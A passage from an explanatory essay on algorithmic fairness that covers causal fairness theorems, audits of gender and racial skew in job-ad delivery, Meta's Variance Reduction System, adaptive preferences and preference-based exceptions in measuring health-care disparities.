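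These replies work best for the direct path. A job board stores gender as an entry in a profile, so Zhang and Kuhn could create profiles that differed only in that entry and show that the boards responded to it, without needing a theory of gender. An estimate of the path through preferences is much harder to defend, because no change to a profile reveals what a woman would have wanted if she had lived as a man. Nobody can check that estimate the way engineers can check whether classical mechanics keeps a car on the road. Comparing equally interested men and women avoids the problem, since it doesn't require imagining anyone with a different sex.

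### The policies that causal fairness selects

Even if every assumption holds, a causally fair rule may have results that almost nobody wants. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove this with the example of a college that has a limited number of places. Everyone with a say in admissions wants more students to graduate, and some also want more students from an under-represented group. For each of them, the value of admitting an applicant with record *x* is

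*u*(*x*) = P(graduates if admitted | *x*) + λ × (1 if in the group, otherwise 0),

where λ ≥ 0 is the weight that person gives to diversity. A policy is "strongly Pareto dominated" if all of these people, whatever their λ, would prefer some other policy that fits the same number of places.

Their first theorem shows that this is true of almost every causally fair policy, and that the exceptions are mathematical coincidences. It covers counterfactual fairness, path-specific fairness and two rules that require equal admission rates among people with the same potential outcomes. The theorem assumes that the people judging the policy agree on which applicants are worth admitting at all and rank applicants within each group in the same order. It also assumes that the applicants' values vary smoothly, without large clusters at exactly the same value.

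The proof uses the fact that an efficient policy admits everyone above a threshold, which may differ between groups. A causal rule requires several quantities to balance at once, and no set of thresholds normally balances them all. In a simulation with 100,000 applicants, each causally fair policy produced fewer graduates and less diversity than the college could have achieved.

A second theorem shows that counterfactual fairness can require a college to admit applicants by lottery. Under counterfactual fairness, the chance of the applicant most likely to be admitted must equal the average chance of all the people she might have been in the other group. Since nobody has a better chance than she does, the average can equal hers only if all those people have the same chance. If she might have had any test score, this means everyone in the other group must have the same chance as she does. The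 same argument in the other direction shows that everyone in her own group must have that chance too. If the college also knew applicants' ages, and race didn't affect age, it could select by age but still not by test score.

On the job board, 520 people see the ad. If some interested women would not have been interested had they been men, a counterfactually fair board with data only on gender and interest must choose the viewers by lottery. The ad would then reach about 156 interested people, 52 of them women. Without the fairness requirement, the board could show it to all 200 interested women and 320 interested men.

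Nilforoshan and colleagues acknowledge exceptions to the lottery result. If race changes everyone's test score by the same amount, the college can use thresholds that differ by that amount. The earlier warehouse-ad rule is one such exception, because being a man added exactly 10 points to everybody's interest. Nilforoshan and colleagues consider such uniform effects unusual. The second theorem also doesn't cover versions of path-specific fairness that condition on only part of a person's record.

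The theorems' implications for preferences depend on which paths a rule forbids. Suppose a rule forbids the job board from responding to gender directly but lets it respond to interest. The second theorem then requires only that everyone with the same interest has the same chance of seeing the ad, so the board can still show the ad to interested people first. The first theorem doesn't apply to this rule, because a person's interest is the same on both sides of the comparison, which violates the theorem's smoothness condition. The theorems are therefore a strong objection to removing gender's influence on preferences, but not to treating equally interested people alike.

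Later work has mostly accepted the result and looked for other ways to pursue fairness. *Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms using Causal Inference* (2023) proposes a measure that many efficient policies can satisfy. *Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them* (2023) agrees that causal rules can select policies that seem unfair, and recommends improving the system's goal. *Pragmatic Fairness* (2023) looks for the best result the available actions can achieve while limiting disparities, without modelling an imaginary fair world. Plečko and Bareinboim found on several real datasets that causal fairness and usefulness are almost always in tension.

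The theorem covers only the preferences of people who care about graduation and diversity. Someone who thinks it wrong in itself for a college to reward expensive test preparation might prefer a policy that all of those people would reject. The efficient policies may also need different thresholds for different groups, which the law often restricts.

Silva separates predictions from decisions. In his view, counterfactual fairness restricts how a college predicts an applicant's success, and the college can then add other aims, such as a minimum intake from some group, when it decides whom to admit. Nilforoshan and colleagues apply such rules to the decisions. The distinction matters less on a job board that shows each person the jobs with the highest predicted scores, because there the prediction almost entirely determines the decision.

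## What can experiments on a running platform show?

Most of the methods so far use existing records and rely on causal assumptions that those records can't confirm. An experimenter can avoid some of these assumptions by changing one thing and holding the rest fixed, as Zhang and Kuhn did with gender on Chinese job boards. Outsiders have run many such experiments on job ads, because anyone can buy an ad and the platform then reports who saw it.

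### How an ad reaches a viewer

An advertiser chooses an audience, a budget and an objective, such as showing the ad to as many people as possible or getting the most clicks. Whenever somebody in that audience opens the site or app, the platform holds an auction among the ads aimed at that person. On Facebook, which Meta owns, the ad with the highest total value wins. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula as

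total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score.

The estimated action rate is the platform's prediction of how likely this person is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. The platform usually chooses the bids as well, within the advertiser's budget.

A job ad can therefore fail to reach women for different reasons. If an employer bids $1 per click and the platform predicts a 2% chance that a person will click, the ad is worth 2 cents in that person's auction, leaving aside the quality score.

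| | Value of the job ad | Value of the best rival ad | Which ad appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 2.0 cents | 1.8 cents | Job ad |
| Woman, if the platform predicts fewer clicks from her | 1.5 cents | 1.8 cents | Rival ad |
| Woman, if a shop pays extra to reach women | 2.0 cents | 2.5 cents | Rival ad |

The employer learns only that men saw the ad and women didn't. At least five explanations could account for a mostly male audience:

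| Explanation | Example |
|---|---|
| Who was online | More men than women used the site while the ad ran |
| Competing bids | Shops pay more to reach women |
| Qualifications | More men in the audience have the required licence |
| Users' interest | More men want the job |
| The platform's prediction | The program underestimates women's interest |

The advertiser may also have aimed the ad at men, but the researchers below ruled this out by targeting both sexes. The effects of users' interests and the platform's predictions are the hardest to separate, because a platform that predicts fewer clicks from women may be right.

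### The price of reaching women

Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, showed Facebook users in 191 countries an ad offering information about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The ad could be shown to any adult and appeared about 4.5 million times. Men received 28% more of these views than women, and 45% more among people aged 35 to 44.

Women clicked on the ad in 0.167% of views and men in 0.131%, so Lambrecht and Tucker rejected the idea that the program had learned that women weren't interested. They also cited evidence that women use Facebook at least as much as men. The gap between the numbers of men and women the ad reached wasn't reliably larger or smaller in countries where women had more education or were more likely to work.

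Prices were a better explanation. Facebook's recommended bid averaged 45 cents per click and was about 5 cents higher for women than for men. The difference was largest for women aged 25 to 44. The advertiser had set the same maximum bid for everyone, so it would have lost more auctions for women. Data from a separate online retailer suggested why other advertisers might pay more to reach women. Women who clicked on its ads were more likely than men who did so to put something in their shopping basket.

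Smaller campaigns in the United States also reached more men:

| Platform | Cost or budget | Views by men | Views by women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's display network | $181 | 38,000 | 26,817 |
| Instagram | $100 | 9,595 | 1,560 |
| Twitter | $100 | 66,243 | 52,363 |

Lambrecht and Tucker call their evidence on prices "suggestive rather than conclusive", because they couldn't observe how Facebook's algorithm worked. The click rates are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they cover only the people Facebook chose to show the ad to. Suppose 40% of men and 20% of women are keen on the advertised careers, and keen people click twice as often as others. If the ad reached all the men but only the keen women, women would have the higher click rate even though a smaller share of them were keen.

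In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) tested the price explanation more directly by running the same ad for the same audience with daily budgets from $1 to $50. Men made up more than 55% of viewers at very low budgets and less than 45% at high ones. So an advertiser with little to spend can reach fewer women than men even if the platform makes no prediction about women's interest in the ad.

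### The same audience with different pictures

Ali and colleagues ran an ad for bodybuilding and an ad for cosmetics at the same time, with the same budget, and aimed both at the same group of adults in the United States, selected using random phone numbers. The bodybuilding ad reached an audience that was more than 75% male on average, and the cosmetics ad reached one that was more than 90% female. Both ads faced the same competition and the same mix of people online, so the difference had to come from the ads themselves, not from prices.

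The images caused most of the gender gap between the two ads' audiences. With only a web link and a blank image, the ads reached audiences that were 48% and 40% male. Adding text and a headline changed little, but adding the images restored nearly the whole gap. When the researchers swapped the images six and a half hours into a run, the gender split reversed within an hour. Men's and women's click rates did not change significantly, so viewers' reactions probably did not cause the reversal.

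The researchers then took five stereotypically masculine pictures and five stereotypically feminine ones and made them almost completely transparent, so that people would see only a white square. When the platform could show them to any American adult, the invisible masculine pictures reached an audience that was about 60% male, compared with about 45% for the invisible feminine ones. The split was about the same for the visible versions. Viewers couldn't have preferred one white square to another, so the platform must have classified the images automatically and predicted who would like them. That prediction was wrong for the white squares but may have been right for the visible pictures.

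Ali and colleagues also advertised 11 kinds of job, with five different images for each. Facebook doesn't report viewers' race, so the researchers used North Carolina's voter records to build an audience in which all the white voters lived in some regions and all the Black voters in others, so that a viewer's location indicated their race. The lumber-industry ads reached an audience that was more than 90% male and more than 70% white, while the janitor ads reached one that was more than 65% female and more than 75% Black. The whole study cost over $8,500.

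These comparisons rule out differences in who was online and in competing bids as explanations, but not differences in qualifications or interest. More men than women may want to be lumberjacks or know how to do the work. Ali and colleagues accept that a skewed audience could mean the system is working as intended, for example when it shows country music to white users and hip-hop to Black users.

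### Similar jobs at different employers

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, tried to rule out qualifications as an explanation. They advertised pairs of jobs that require similar skills but whose employers or industries have different proportions of men and women.

| Job | More male | More female |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's: 98% of drivers are men | Instacart: over half of drivers are women |
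| Software engineer | Nvidia: 19% of all employees are women | Netflix: 35% of technical staff are women |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive: women hold 18% of such jobs at car dealers | Reeds Jewelers: women hold 62% of such jobs at jewellers |

Anyone qualified to deliver pizzas is probably qualified to deliver groceries, so if a platform considered only qualifications, the two ads in each pair should reach about the same mix of men and women. Imana and colleagues ran each pair at the same time for the same audience, with neutral pictures and a budget of $50 per ad. They repeated each test with three audiences on both Facebook and LinkedIn, and every ad received at least 340 views. Their experiments cost close to $5,000 in total.

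On Facebook, the ad for the employer or industry with the more female workforce reached a larger share of women in all nine comparisons, by more than chance would explain. On LinkedIn, only one of the nine comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and it was barely significant.

The LinkedIn result is weaker evidence of equal treatment than the Facebook result is of unequal treatment. LinkedIn doesn't report viewers' gender, so the researchers inferred it from the viewers' county, which LinkedIn hid for 31% to 44% of views in the runs with published counts. In those runs, women made up 49% of identifiable views for the Domino's ad and 54% for the Instacart ad. With so few views, the true difference could have been from roughly zero to 12 points. The engineering ads differed by less than a point, and the sales ads differed by 6 points in the opposite direction to the gender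 difference between the industries' workforces. The results show no consistent skew, but the experiment could easily have missed a modest one.

Imana and colleagues also asked Facebook to reach as many people as possible, rather than the people most likely to respond. The gaps shrank but remained statistically significant in seven of nine comparisons. The advertiser's request for responses may have increased the skew, but it can't have been the only cause.

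People with similar qualifications may not be equally interested in a job. Women may prefer delivering groceries to delivering pizzas, perhaps because of the hours, which may be one reason more of them work for Instacart. If so, a platform that predicted interest correctly would also show women the Instacart ad more often. Imana and colleagues regard a skew that qualifications don't explain as potentially unlawful, whether or not it improves engagement. This legal argument about which explanations count doesn't show that the platform misjudged what women want.

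An outsider couldn't use click data to determine whether preferences or the algorithm caused the difference. Facebook gives advertisers click rates by gender, but only for people it chose to show the ad to. If the women who saw the Domino's ad clicked as often as the men, the women who didn't see it might still have been less interested, or they might have been just as interested.

### Tests in other countries

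Global Witness, a campaigning organisation, tested Facebook in more countries but with fewer controls, starting in the United Kingdom. According to BusinessLIVE's *Facebook targets ads along gender lines, Global Witness asserts* (2021), 96% of the people who saw an ad for mechanics there were men, and 95% of those who saw one for childcare work were women. Men were 75% of those who saw an ad for pilots, and women were 77% of those who saw one for psychologists.

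Global Witness later tested real job ads in the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, the Netherlands, India and South Africa. Ekklesia reports that across the six countries, men made up 90.9% of the audience for ads for mechanic jobs, and women made up 78.6% of the audience for ads for preschool teaching jobs. In the Netherlands, 97% of the people who saw an ad for a receptionist were women. The tests led to complaints against Meta and to the Dutch ruling mentioned earlier.

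Not every result followed the pattern. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre notes that women made up only 39% of the audience for the psychologist ad in India, and that the pilot ad reached a more balanced audience in South Africa than elsewhere. The Indian figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the users who could have seen the ad were women. If only a quarter were, a 39% share would mean the ad reached women disproportionately often.

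AlgorithmWatch's *Automated discrimination* describes a similar test in which 4,864 men and 386 women saw an ad for truck drivers. Such results show that large skews also occur outside the United States. But the tests compared jobs that differ in both qualifications and appeal, so they can't show how much of the skew came from users' preferences. A Facebook spokesperson offered preferences as the explanation in a reply quoted by Global Witness, saying the system tries to serve people ads "they will be most interested in".

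Preventing the algorithm from using gender may not remove the skew. After a settlement with civil rights groups, Facebook created a portal for job, housing and credit ads that barred its algorithm from considering gender or age. ProPublica found that one company's ad for drivers, placed through this portal, still had an audience of more than 20,000 people that was 87% male. The algorithm could have inferred gender from other information, or it could have responded to a real difference in interest.

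### Meta's Variance Reduction System

Meta later adopted the Variance Reduction System, which adjusts who sees an ad, whatever the cause of the skew. The system came out of a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice over housing ads. *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024) reports that Meta introduced it for those ads in 2023 and then extended it to job and credit ads. The system didn't cover education ads, and the audit found evidence of racial bias in the delivery of ads for universities.

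For each ad, the system compares two figures for every group. The eligible ratio is the group's share of all the ads that people in the target audience saw over the past 30 days. The delivery ratio is its share of the views of this particular ad. The "variance", which isn't the usual statistical quantity of that name, is

½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|,

where the sum covers all the groups. If women's eligible ratio is 50% and they account for 40% of the ad's views, the variance is 10%. The system then raises or lowers bids to bring the two ratios closer. For housing ads with at least 1,000 views, the settlement requires a variance of no more than 10% by gender for 91.7% of ads, and by estimated race for 81% of ads.

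This target does not depend on what people want. Suppose men and women on the invented job board saw equal numbers of ads overall. The board's actual audience of 360 men and 160 women would have a variance of 19%. A flawless board, which would show the ad to the 400 men and 200 women who want the job, would still have a variance of 17%. Both miss the 10% standard. The system can therefore reduce an unfair gap without anyone finding out what caused it, but it also reduces gaps that come from people's preferences.

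Imana, Shen and colleagues tested the system from outside by running each ad twice, once labelled as a housing ad, which turns the system on, and once without the label. The ads were all for things other than housing, including a hair product, golf, universities, insurance and financial services. The researchers made 36 comparisons, half for race and half for gender. They spent $20 on each ad and used audiences of 30,000 people with equal numbers of Black and white men and women.

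Without the system, the variance by race was above 10% in all 18 comparisons. With it, the variance fell below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15 of them. The variance by gender was below 5% in 15 of 18 comparisons even without the system, so there was less to correct.

The researchers couldn't see Meta's eligible ratios, so they estimated them from the average audience of the ads that ran with the system on. This made those ads more likely to appear close to the target. But estimating the target this way wouldn't make the ads' audiences similar to one another, and with the system on, even ads as different as those for golf and the hair product reached audiences with similar shares of Black viewers.

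Despite the improvement, ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average with the system on, and reaching each person cost 12% more. In four of six comparisons for the hair-product ad, both groups saw the ad less. Philosophers and lawyers call this levelling down, because it narrows a gap without making anyone better off. Levelling down isn't inevitable, though. When the researchers turned Meta's system off and split the same $20 equally among Black women, Black men, white women and white men, the ads generally reached more people in every group than with it on.

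The system may have less effect on job ads, for which Meta has no binding targets. The hair-product ad's audience was 60–65% Black without the system, 43–44% Black when the ad was labelled as a housing ad, and 55–60% Black when it was labelled as a job or credit ad. But this result comes from one product and three audiences, and does not cover gender.

The settlement's measure also has gaps. Because it counts views rather than people, an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times would count as balanced. It also gives every ad above the minimum number of views the same weight. Using 32,867 political ads as a stand-in, Imana, Shen and colleagues calculated that the largest 19% of ads accounted for 79% of all views. In principle, Meta could therefore meet the 81% target for race while leaving most views uncorrected, although the researchers don't show that it does.

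### What only the platform can test

A platform could separate the explanations by changing its own auction. It could first divide the target audience at random into three groups and deliver the same job ad to each in a different way. The percentages here are invented:

| How the platform delivers the ad | Men's share of viewers |
|---|---|
| To random people who are online | 52% |
| By auction, using the same estimated action rate for everyone | 58% |
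| By auction, using the usual individual predictions | 70% |

Of the 20 points above an even split, 2 come from who was online, 6 from competing bids, and 12 from individual predictions. As with earlier decompositions, removing the causes in a different order could give somewhat different figures.

The platform could then check its predictions for everyone in the first group, including people it would never normally have shown the ad, against how many applied. Suppose it predicted that 2% of the men and 1% of the women would apply, and 2% of each did. The model would have underestimated women's interest. If only 1% of the women applied, the prediction would be right on average, and the 12 points would reflect a real difference in how likely men and women were to apply. Even so, the auction might have enlarged that difference, much as a cut-off does, because only the winning ad appears. The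 platform would also have to check the predictions for different kinds of women, since errors in opposite directions could cancel out.

The same test would help with the pizza and grocery jobs. Random delivery would show whether women respond more to Instacart's job ads than to Domino's, and the platform could compare that difference with what its model predicted. It could also remove the company names from the ads and measure how much its predictions changed, without showing the altered ads to anyone.

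An experiment with random delivery needs many viewers because few people respond to ads. A platform would have to show the ad to about 180,000 men and 180,000 women to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as the one between men's and women's click rates in Lambrecht and Tucker's test. Applications are better evidence of interest than clicks but are rarer, so measuring them could require an even larger test.

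Ali and colleagues suggest random delivery as a possible permanent remedy for some ads, but a platform could learn much from using it on a small share of ads. Outside checks of Meta's system currently provide much less information. The reviewer under the settlement, a consulting firm that Meta pays, receives totals for each housing ad, from which it recalculates the variance. It has no access to Meta's internal data, runs no test ads and receives no information on costs. Imana, Shen and colleagues propose giving auditors privacy-protected access to the figures that decide the auctions. To find out whether the predictions are fair to women, auditors would also need to know how women respond to ads the platform would normally not show them.

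## What if the preferences were formed under unequal conditions or with poor information?

Suppose a platform shows a job ad to people at random and confirms its prediction that half as many women as men want the job. The women may still have lost interest for unfair reasons. Their schools may have steered them away from the subject, or an earlier version of the platform may rarely have shown them such jobs. Employers have used women's lack of interest as a legal defence, so it matters whether a sincere preference excuses a gap regardless of how that preference formed.

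### Sour grapes

In La Fontaine's version of the fable, a starving fox can't reach some ripe grapes and declares them too green to eat. Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983, reissued in 2016), used the fox to argue against a version of utilitarianism that judges a society by how well it satisfies people's wants. A utilitarian of this kind would see no loss in keeping the grapes from the fox, since he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them because he was sure he couldn't have them, so his preference is a poor justification for keeping them from him. Elster uses the term "adaptive preference" for a preference that people have fitted in this way to what is possible for them.

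The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen worried more about people who stop expecting much for themselves. He cited a 1944 survey near Calcutta in which nearly half of the widowers, but only 2.5% of the widows, described their health as poor or indifferent, although the widows were generally more deprived. Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, discusses Jayamma, who carried bricks at an Indian kiln for less pay than the men and with no chance of promotion. She didn't protest, because she thought that was how things were.

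*Sen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance*, which is about young people who had rejected higher education, distinguishes Elster's concern with rationalisation from Sen and Nussbaum's concern with self-abnegation. A young man who calls university a waste of time and another who thinks it isn't for people like him would both say in a survey that they don't want to go. An auditor with only their answers or clicks couldn't tell either of them from someone who had weighed the options and preferred a trade.

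Discounting such answers risks telling people that they don't know their own minds. Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), denies that people who adapt to deprivation generally lack autonomy, because many are making reasoned trade-offs among bad options. She would question a preference only if it conflicts with the person's basic flourishing, arose in bad conditions and would probably change in better ones. She also wants outsiders to make this judgment with the person.

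*In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) goes further, arguing that many adaptive preferences are fully rational. They differ from the fox's in how the person herself judges the change. A climber who takes up painting after an injury has adapted to having fewer options, but she may be glad of the change and not want to undo it. Jayamma's acceptance of her wages is harder to classify by this standard, because someone who has stopped expecting better may also approve of having stopped.

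It would also be disrespectful to examine only the wishes of women and minorities. A man who never considered nursing because he thought of it as women's work has adapted his preferences too. Nussbaum's remedy avoids some of these difficulties because she wants governments to guarantee people real opportunities and leave them free to decline.

### Choice and circumstance

Some philosophers ask instead whether people are responsible for their preferences. *Equality of Opportunity* (Roemer and Trannoy, 2014) follows this debate from John Rawls onwards. Ronald Dworkin held that people should bear the cost of tastes they are glad to have. G. A. Cohen replied in 1989 that this depends on whether they could have avoided forming the taste or could now get rid of it. For example, a woman might love looking after small children, which pays badly, and have grown up hearing that such work suits girls.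 For Dworkin, the low pay is a cost of her own ambition. Cohen could treat it as partly bad luck, even though she is happy in her work.

The economist John Roemer turned the distinction into a method. In his 1995 Boston Review essay *Equality and Responsibility*, he imagines a parent who gives three children equal opportunities until they grow up. One then decides to teach music and another to climb Everest, which costs far more. On the view Roemer describes, the parent can still leave all three equal shares, because they formed their ambitions after a fair start.

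Few people get such a start, so Roemer compares each person only with others in similar circumstances. Society lists the factors beyond people's control that influence a choice, and people who share them form a "type". A person's rank within her type measures how responsibly she has acted. In his example, the median 60-year-old white female professor has smoked for 8 years and the median 60-year-old Black male steelworker for 30, so the two count as equally responsible.

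| Person | Years of smoking | Position within own type | How responsibly they acted, on Roemer's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor | 8 | Median | As responsibly as the steelworker who smoked for 30 years |
| Steelworker | 30 | Median | As responsibly as the professor who smoked for 8 years |
| Steelworker | 8 | Below the median | More responsibly than the professor who smoked for 8 years |
| Professor | 30 | Above the median | Less responsibly than the steelworker who smoked for 30 years |

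If the state pays for the median professor's lung cancer treatment, it should also pay for the median steelworker's. The steelworker smoked for 22 years longer, but he isn't responsible for belonging to a group in which smoking for that long is so common.

Roemer (2009), in *How to equalize opportunities*, writes an outcome as *u*(*C*, *e*, φ), where *C* stands for circumstances, *e* for effort and φ for policy. Everyone in a type has the same circumstances and faces the same policy, so a person's rank in effort is also her rank in outcomes. Opportunities are therefore equal when

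P(outcome ≤ *y* | type *t*) = P(outcome ≤ *y* | type *t*′) for every level *y* and all types *t* and *t*′.

If gender is the only circumstance and seeing a job ad is the outcome, this is demographic parity. On the hypothetical job board, it would mean showing the ad to many women who don't want the job.

That result is less odd given that Roemer's outcomes don't depend on what people want. His imaginary health minister tries to equalise opportunities for a long life, however much each person wants one. This makes sense for health or income, which nearly everyone has reason to want. It makes less sense for an ad if the board is meant to serve people's tastes, but more if the ad can lead to better pay.

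Roemer would apply his method only to education and training, and use merit when people compete for jobs. For example, a medical school might favour disadvantaged applicants while a licensing board looked only at surgical skill. An ad for an apprenticeship is closer to training than an ad for a surgeon is, so his method would fit it better.

The method requires large changes outside any platform. Roemer and Julian Betts calculated what it would have taken to equalise young American men's wage prospects as far as possible across four levels of maternal education. Schools would have had to spend about five times as much per pupil on the least advantaged group as on the most advantaged.

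The result depends on which circumstances are listed, and Roemer leaves the list to politics. When people are compared by rank, anything missing from the list counts as their own doing, so a longer list attributes less to choice. After evidence emerged that cigarette makers had deliberately made their products more addictive, Roemer suggested adding people's susceptibility to nicotine. David Jenkins raises a deeper objection, that effort may not be comparable at all between people in radically unequal circumstances.

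### The exception for preferences in medicine

Medical researchers have had to turn these ideas into measurements. In 2003, the Institute of Medicine's *Unequal Treatment* defined disparities in health care as racial or ethnic differences in quality that are not due to access or to "clinical needs, preferences, and appropriateness of intervention". This definition is narrower than the usual one, which includes any measured gap.

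The exception for preferences applies only if a patient's choice is based on "a full and accurate understanding of treatment options". If doctors explain an operation badly to Black patients and those patients decline it, the resulting difference in care can still be a disparity. The Institute acknowledged that patients' preferences and doctors' explanations influence each other, but found it useful to separate them.

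*Population Health Could Do Far More to Mitigate Health Disparities* uses implanted defibrillators to show why the reason for a group difference matters. Black Americans receive fewer of them than white Americans with comparable medical reasons for having one. It is unfair if doctors counsel Black patients less often, but if Black patients receive the same counselling and choose surgery less often, a target of equal implantation rates could override their wishes.

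*Implementing the Institute of Medicine definition of disparities* (McGuire, Alegría and colleagues, 2006) uses a survey of 9,585 Americans to measure disparities in outpatient mental health care. It defines a disparity as any difference in care that health or preferences don't justify, including differences that arise through income and insurance. The basic method is to predict how much care a minority group would receive if it had white people's health but kept its own income and insurance, and then compare the prediction with the care white people receive.

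Suppose that only people with depression receive care, and that in both groups 60% of people with depression who have insurance receive it, compared with 20% of those who don't.

| | White people | Minority group |
|---|---|---|
| Have depression | 20% | 10% |
| Of these, have insurance | 75% | 25% |
| Of these with depression, receive care | 50% | 30% |
| Everyone who receives care | 10% | 3% |

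The raw gap is 7 points. If the minority group had depression as often as white people do, 6% of its members would receive care, so the disparity under this method is 4 points. An ordinary regression that controlled for both depression and insurance would show no disparity, because insured patients fare equally well in both groups, and so do uninsured patients. According to a 2008 summary of the paper by SAMHSA, the US government's mental health agency, McGuire and colleagues found larger disparities for Black and Latino Americans than other studies did.

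Later researchers have adjusted for health in different ways. *Comparing methods of racial and ethnic disparities measurement across different settings* includes a rank-based method that assigns each minority patient the health needs of the white patient at the same rank. But preferences are harder to adjust for than health, and researchers sometimes can't apply the definition's exception for preferences because they lack the data. *Racial/Ethnic Disparities in Mental Health Care Utilization among U.S. College Students* applied the definition to 13,028 students by adjusting for health status, so any difference between groups in how much students wanted treatment would have remained in the estimates.

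### Knee replacement

Knee replacement is one of the few cases in which researchers have both measured preferences directly and tried to change what patients know. The operation is an effective treatment for severe knee arthritis, which is painful and disabling, but it is major surgery and patients can reasonably decline it. *Racial Differences in Utilization of … Knee Replacement Surgery* (Good, Krall and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence from the United States. In one study covering 2015 to 2019, Black patients were 37% less likely than white patients to have the operation, after adjustment for income, insurance, age, sex, weight and language.

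Kwoh, Vina and colleagues (2015), in *Determinants of patient preferences for total knee replacement*, asked 514 white and 285 Black patients with chronic knee pain whether they would have the operation if their pain became severe and their doctor recommended it. Among white patients, 80% were definitely or probably willing, compared with 62% of Black patients. The Black patients had worse symptoms, averaging 54 on a 100-point scale of pain, stiffness and disability, compared with 43 for the white patients.

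The odds of being willing were therefore 4 to 1 for white patients and about 1.6 to 1 for Black patients, a ratio of 0.41. Kwoh and colleagues tested what could account for the difference:

| What the analysis holds constant | Black patients' odds of being willing, relative to white patients |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.41 |
| Personal background and severity of symptoms | 0.43 |
| The same, plus knowledge of the operation | 0.54 |
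| The same, plus expectations, trust, religiosity and contact with doctors | 0.45 |

Only knowledge clearly narrowed the difference, and most of the difference remained. Even the role of knowledge is uncertain, because the ratio fell back to 0.45 when the researchers added the other variables. An earlier study of veterans, however, found that patients' expectations of the operation explained the whole difference in willingness. A few survey questions also measure understanding only crudely, and any differences in understanding that they miss will look like differences in preference.

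Patients learn about the operation partly from people who have had it. In Kwoh and colleagues' study, 85% of willing patients had a friend or relative who had undergone hip or knee surgery, compared with 77% of unwilling ones. If fewer Black patients have the operation, their friends hear about fewer successes, so the present gap may help keep later patients reluctant.

However, some of the reluctance may be well founded, since Black patients may be right to expect worse results than white patients. Good and colleagues cite a large meta-analysis in which Black patients had 20% higher odds of complications after knee replacement, and registry data in which their rate of repeat surgery was 26% higher, although other studies found no difference or the reverse. Black patients are also more likely to have the operation at hospitals that do few knee replacements.

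Surgeons' decisions also seem to follow patients' wishes. In a study of 120 Black and 337 white veterans that Good and colleagues describe, Black patients' odds of receiving a recommendation for surgery were 0.46 times those of white patients. Adjusting for how willing patients had said they were to have surgery raised the ratio to 0.78, which was no longer statistically significant. Stated preferences therefore accounted for most of the gap in recommendations.

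A group difference in willingness to have surgery doesn't clear the surgeons or the doctors who saw the patients earlier. In a lecture reported by Penn LDI, a health-economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, the physician Said Ibrahim said that surgeons often assess how ready a patient seems for a major operation. A patient may seem unready because nobody has explained the operation to her. Controlling for willingness would then hide the effect of poor communication, much as controlling for diplomas hid the effect of Duke Power's hiring rule. The Institute of Medicine found only small racial differences in how often patients refuse recommended treatment, but we can't learn much from refusals about patients who were never offered treatment.

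Ibrahim, Blum and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of a Decision Aid on Access to Total Knee Replacement*, tested whether better information changes what patients do. Between 2010 and 2014, they recruited 336 Black patients aged 50 or over with chronic knee pain at three medical centres in Philadelphia. They randomly assigned patients either to watch a 40-minute video on the treatments and how well each works, or to receive a booklet about living with arthritis that didn't mention surgery. The surgeons didn't know which patients had watched the video.

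Within 12 months, 14.8% of the video group had a knee replaced, compared with 7.7% of the booklet group. If the groups were equal in size, that is about 25 operations compared with 13, so the true difference could be from almost nothing to about 14 percentage points. Surgeons also recommended the operation more often to patients in the video group, but this difference was small enough to be due to chance.

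The trial is good evidence that some Black patients were going without an operation they would have chosen. It is weaker evidence that the video changed anyone's preferences, because the video tended to have more effect on patients who were already willing to have surgery. It may have helped them ask for something they wanted. Because the booklet left out surgery, the trial can't separate the effect of carefully explaining the operation from the effect of mentioning it.

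The trial also does not show how much of the racial gap would close, because it included no white patients. Other studies have linked decision aids to fewer elective operations, so a similar video might reduce the number of white patients who choose surgery, narrowing the gap further. In *Reducing gender disparities in post-total knee arthroplasty expectations through a decision aid*, Volkmann and FitzGerald (2015) studied both women and men and found that a similar aid reduced the difference in what they expected from the operation.

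The gap also changes for reasons that have little to do with what patients want. In 2016, Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, began paying some hospitals a single sum for a joint replacement and all the care that followed. Ibrahim said in his lecture that the gap in operations then widened, especially for African American patients.

### Does the difference survive information and access?

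The knee-replacement research suggests a practical test. Give people in both groups accurate information and a real chance to take the option, and see whether they still choose differently. A job board could try this by randomly assigning its users to see the ordinary ad, an ad with full information about pay, hours and how women fare at the company, or an ad with the same information plus an offer of childcare and a paid trial shift. The results here are invented:

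| What people are offered | Men interested | Women interested | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ad | 40% | 20% | 20 points |
| Full information | 42% | 28% | 14 points |
| Full information, childcare and a trial shift | 44% | 36% | 8 points |

If a preference is what someone would choose among options she knows about and can have, only 8 of the original 20 points came from different preferences, and the other 12 came from missing information and options. The test also lets people act on their own wishes. A woman gets a better offer and can still turn it down, so nobody has to decide on her behalf that her reluctance isn't genuine.

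A difference that disappears is more informative than one that survives, because a video or a trial shift may do little to change a taste that took 20 years to form. The remaining 8 points could therefore still reflect unequal schooling. On Cohen's view, that schooling would matter even if no offer could now change the women's minds. Khader would be slower to question their choice, particularly if they were doing well in other work.

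Accurate information can also strengthen a preference that exists because of unfair treatment. If the company treats women badly, telling them so will reduce their interest, and the difference will remain or grow in the test. The same could happen with knee replacement if Black patients learned that they face more complications. In both cases people would be making a sound choice, and the remedy would be to improve the workplace or the hospital rather than change their minds.

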